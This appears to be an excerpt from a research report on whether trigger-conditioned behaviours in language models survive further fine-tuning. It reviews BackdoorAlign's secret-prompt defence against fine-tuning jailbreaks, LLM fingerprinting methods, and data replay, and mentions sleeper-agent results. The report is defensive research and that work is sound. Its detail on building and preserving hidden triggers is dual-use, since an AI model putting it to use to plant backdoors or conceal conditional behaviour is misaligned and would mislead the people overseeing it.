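When a company lets customers fine-tune its model, their data can weaken the model's refusals. To counter this, the company can use replay, adding safety examples that pair harmful requests with refusals to the same run. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary safety examples with BackdoorAlign, a method that ties refusal to a trigger. With BackdoorAlign, the company puts a secret prompt of random tokens before each safety example, and later adds the same prompt to every customer request without showing it to the customer.

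The researchers fine-tuned two models on harmful examples together with 11 safety examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse.

| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Before customer fine-tuning | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful examples only | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| Plus ordinary safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| Plus safety examples with the secret prompt | 3.6% | 14.9% |

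The last Llama model failed to refuse 3.6% of harmful requests with the secret prompt and 26.2% when Wang and colleagues left it out at test time. Adding the prompt to the model trained on ordinary safety examples barely helped, so training with the prompt had created its link to refusal. In this report's terms, refusal had an activation rate of about 96% and leaked to about 74% of harmful requests without the trigger. That much leakage would be high for a backdoor, but it is welcome here because the model should refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger.

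The customer's harmful examples may have strengthened the trigger because they showed similar requests without the secret prompt and with the opposite response, much like the contrast examples in the number-list experiments. The method still worked when harmful examples were a small part of a larger dataset. With 1,000 examples of summarizing conversations in the mixture, the rate of failures to refuse was 72.0% with no safety examples, 22.6% with ordinary safety examples, and 10.6% with safety examples that included the secret prompt. The quality of the summaries hardly changed.

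The choice of safety examples also mattered. Llama's 3.6% rate came from using one example from each of 11 categories of harm. A random selection gave 7.6%, and examples written by a language model gave 20.7%. Covering many kinds of harm apparently made each example more useful.

The ordinary safety examples are close to replay for Llama-2-7B-Chat, because the same model wrote the refusals in them before the customer's fine-tuning. Adding the secret prompt goes beyond replay, since it teaches the model a new condition. In both cases the safety examples were present throughout the harmful fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how long the refusals would last if a customer trained the model again without them.

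### Fingerprints have to last without replay

An owner who releases a model's weights can't add examples to the training that other people do afterwards, so a model fingerprint has to survive that training without them. A fingerprint is a harmless pair of a secret key and a fixed response. If someone fine-tunes the model and passes it off as their own, the owner can enter the key and check for the response.

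*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* taught 11 models ten such pairs each, with five ordinary instructions mixed in for every pair. It then fine-tuned the models on tens of thousands of ordinary examples. In the first version, which taught the pairs through full fine-tuning, ten of the models then gave the secret response to only 32% to 44% of the keys, and the other model to 78%. A version that presented the key as a conversation and trained only on the response preserved all the fingerprints in 11 of 12 combinations of model and later dataset, and 75% of them in the remaining one. The paper reports 100% activation for its method before the later fine-tuning.

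However, some of these models became less precise about which keys triggered the secret response. Ordinary prompts never produced it, but after training on one later dataset, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model gave it for 35.7% of similar but wrong keys.

Another version had 100% survival in every model, but its test was easier to pass. The owner combines the fine-tuned model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, with the original model's other weights and a private add-on. If this combination responds to the key, that shows where the embeddings came from, but not that the fine-tuned model itself would still react.

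Larger numbers of fingerprints are harder to keep. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 1,024 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They compared random responses with responses that were plausible but uncommon for the original model. To protect the model's general abilities during fingerprinting, they also tried replaying text generated by the original model and averaging the new weights with the old ones.

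| Response | Protections | Fingerprints surviving | General benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 39.8% | 43.5 |
| Random | Yes | 8.9% | 55.8 |
| Plausible but uncommon | No | 97.1% | 58.0 |
| Plausible but uncommon | Yes | 77% | 61.1 |

Before Alpaca training, the model had reproduced about 99% of the plausible responses. These responses probably lasted better because they required a smaller change to what the model already tended to say. The protections kept the model more useful but made the fingerprints easier to lose. The experiment applied both protections together, so it can't show how much replay contributed to either effect. Still, replaying ordinary data protects ordinary abilities and can leave a new triggered behavior weaker when that data doesn't contain the trigger.

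With 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived further training. Nasery and colleagues suggest that the model learns each fingerprint less firmly as their number grows, so more of them are close to being forgotten. Fingerprints can also stop working without further training. Putting another prompt before the key reduced successful responses from about 99% to 55%. Including such prompts when teaching the fingerprints restored the rate to 98.5%.

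More recent papers also report that fingerprints survive fine-tuning well. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), nearly all the tested models with 3 or 7 billion parameters kept a working fingerprint after three passes through a fine-tuning dataset, while a half-billion-parameter model did slightly worse. The test included only models whose fingerprints had worked perfectly beforehand. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) uses a whole subject, such as health, as the trigger instead of secret keys, and looks for a statistical pattern across many answers on that subject. The pattern was still detectable after instruction tuning. A broad trigger might be harder for a user to filter out than a fixed key.

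### What happens when replay stops?

Replay can maintain a behavior without making it more robust. In the two-weight example, replaying both kinds of data holds b at a point where the pull of the old data balances the pull of the new. Replay doesn't weaken the pull of the new data, so when replay stops, b falls towards zero at the same proportional rate as it would have without replay. A real network might behave differently, because repeated training on the behavior could change how the network stores it. However, the sleeper-agent experiments gave mixed results on whether longer training makes a behavior more persistent.

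Nobody seems to have tested whether replay preserves a triggered behavior better after separate or joint teaching. Kotha and Liang (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained 150-million-parameter models on web text and a small amount of mathematics, code or instructions. When all the specialized data came in the final stage, mixing in web text improved performance on the specialized data, in the best case by as much as training on 1.87 times as much specialized data would have. When 75% of the specialized data had appeared earlier, replay no longer helped. By analogy, replay might be more useful after separate teaching. But Kotha and Liang replayed general text and measured how well the models learned a new subject, so the result doesn't establish how well either kind of model would keep a triggered behavior.

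A direct comparison would have to distinguish retention from late learning, because replaying triggered and contrast examples together is a form of joint training. In the two-weight example, a model taught in separate blocks, with the contrast block last, starts with an activation of only 0.1, and replay would raise it as the alternating rounds did. The model would be learning the condition properly for the first time, but it would appear to respond very well to replay.

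Researchers could instead train one model in stages and another on shuffled data until both had the same activation and leakage. They would then give both models the same new training with the same replay, and later continue that training without replay. They would have to measure persistence from the last replayed example. If activation were 95% during replay and 20% after 1,000 further batches without it, persistence over those batches would be 20/95, or 21%, however long replay had kept activation at 95%.
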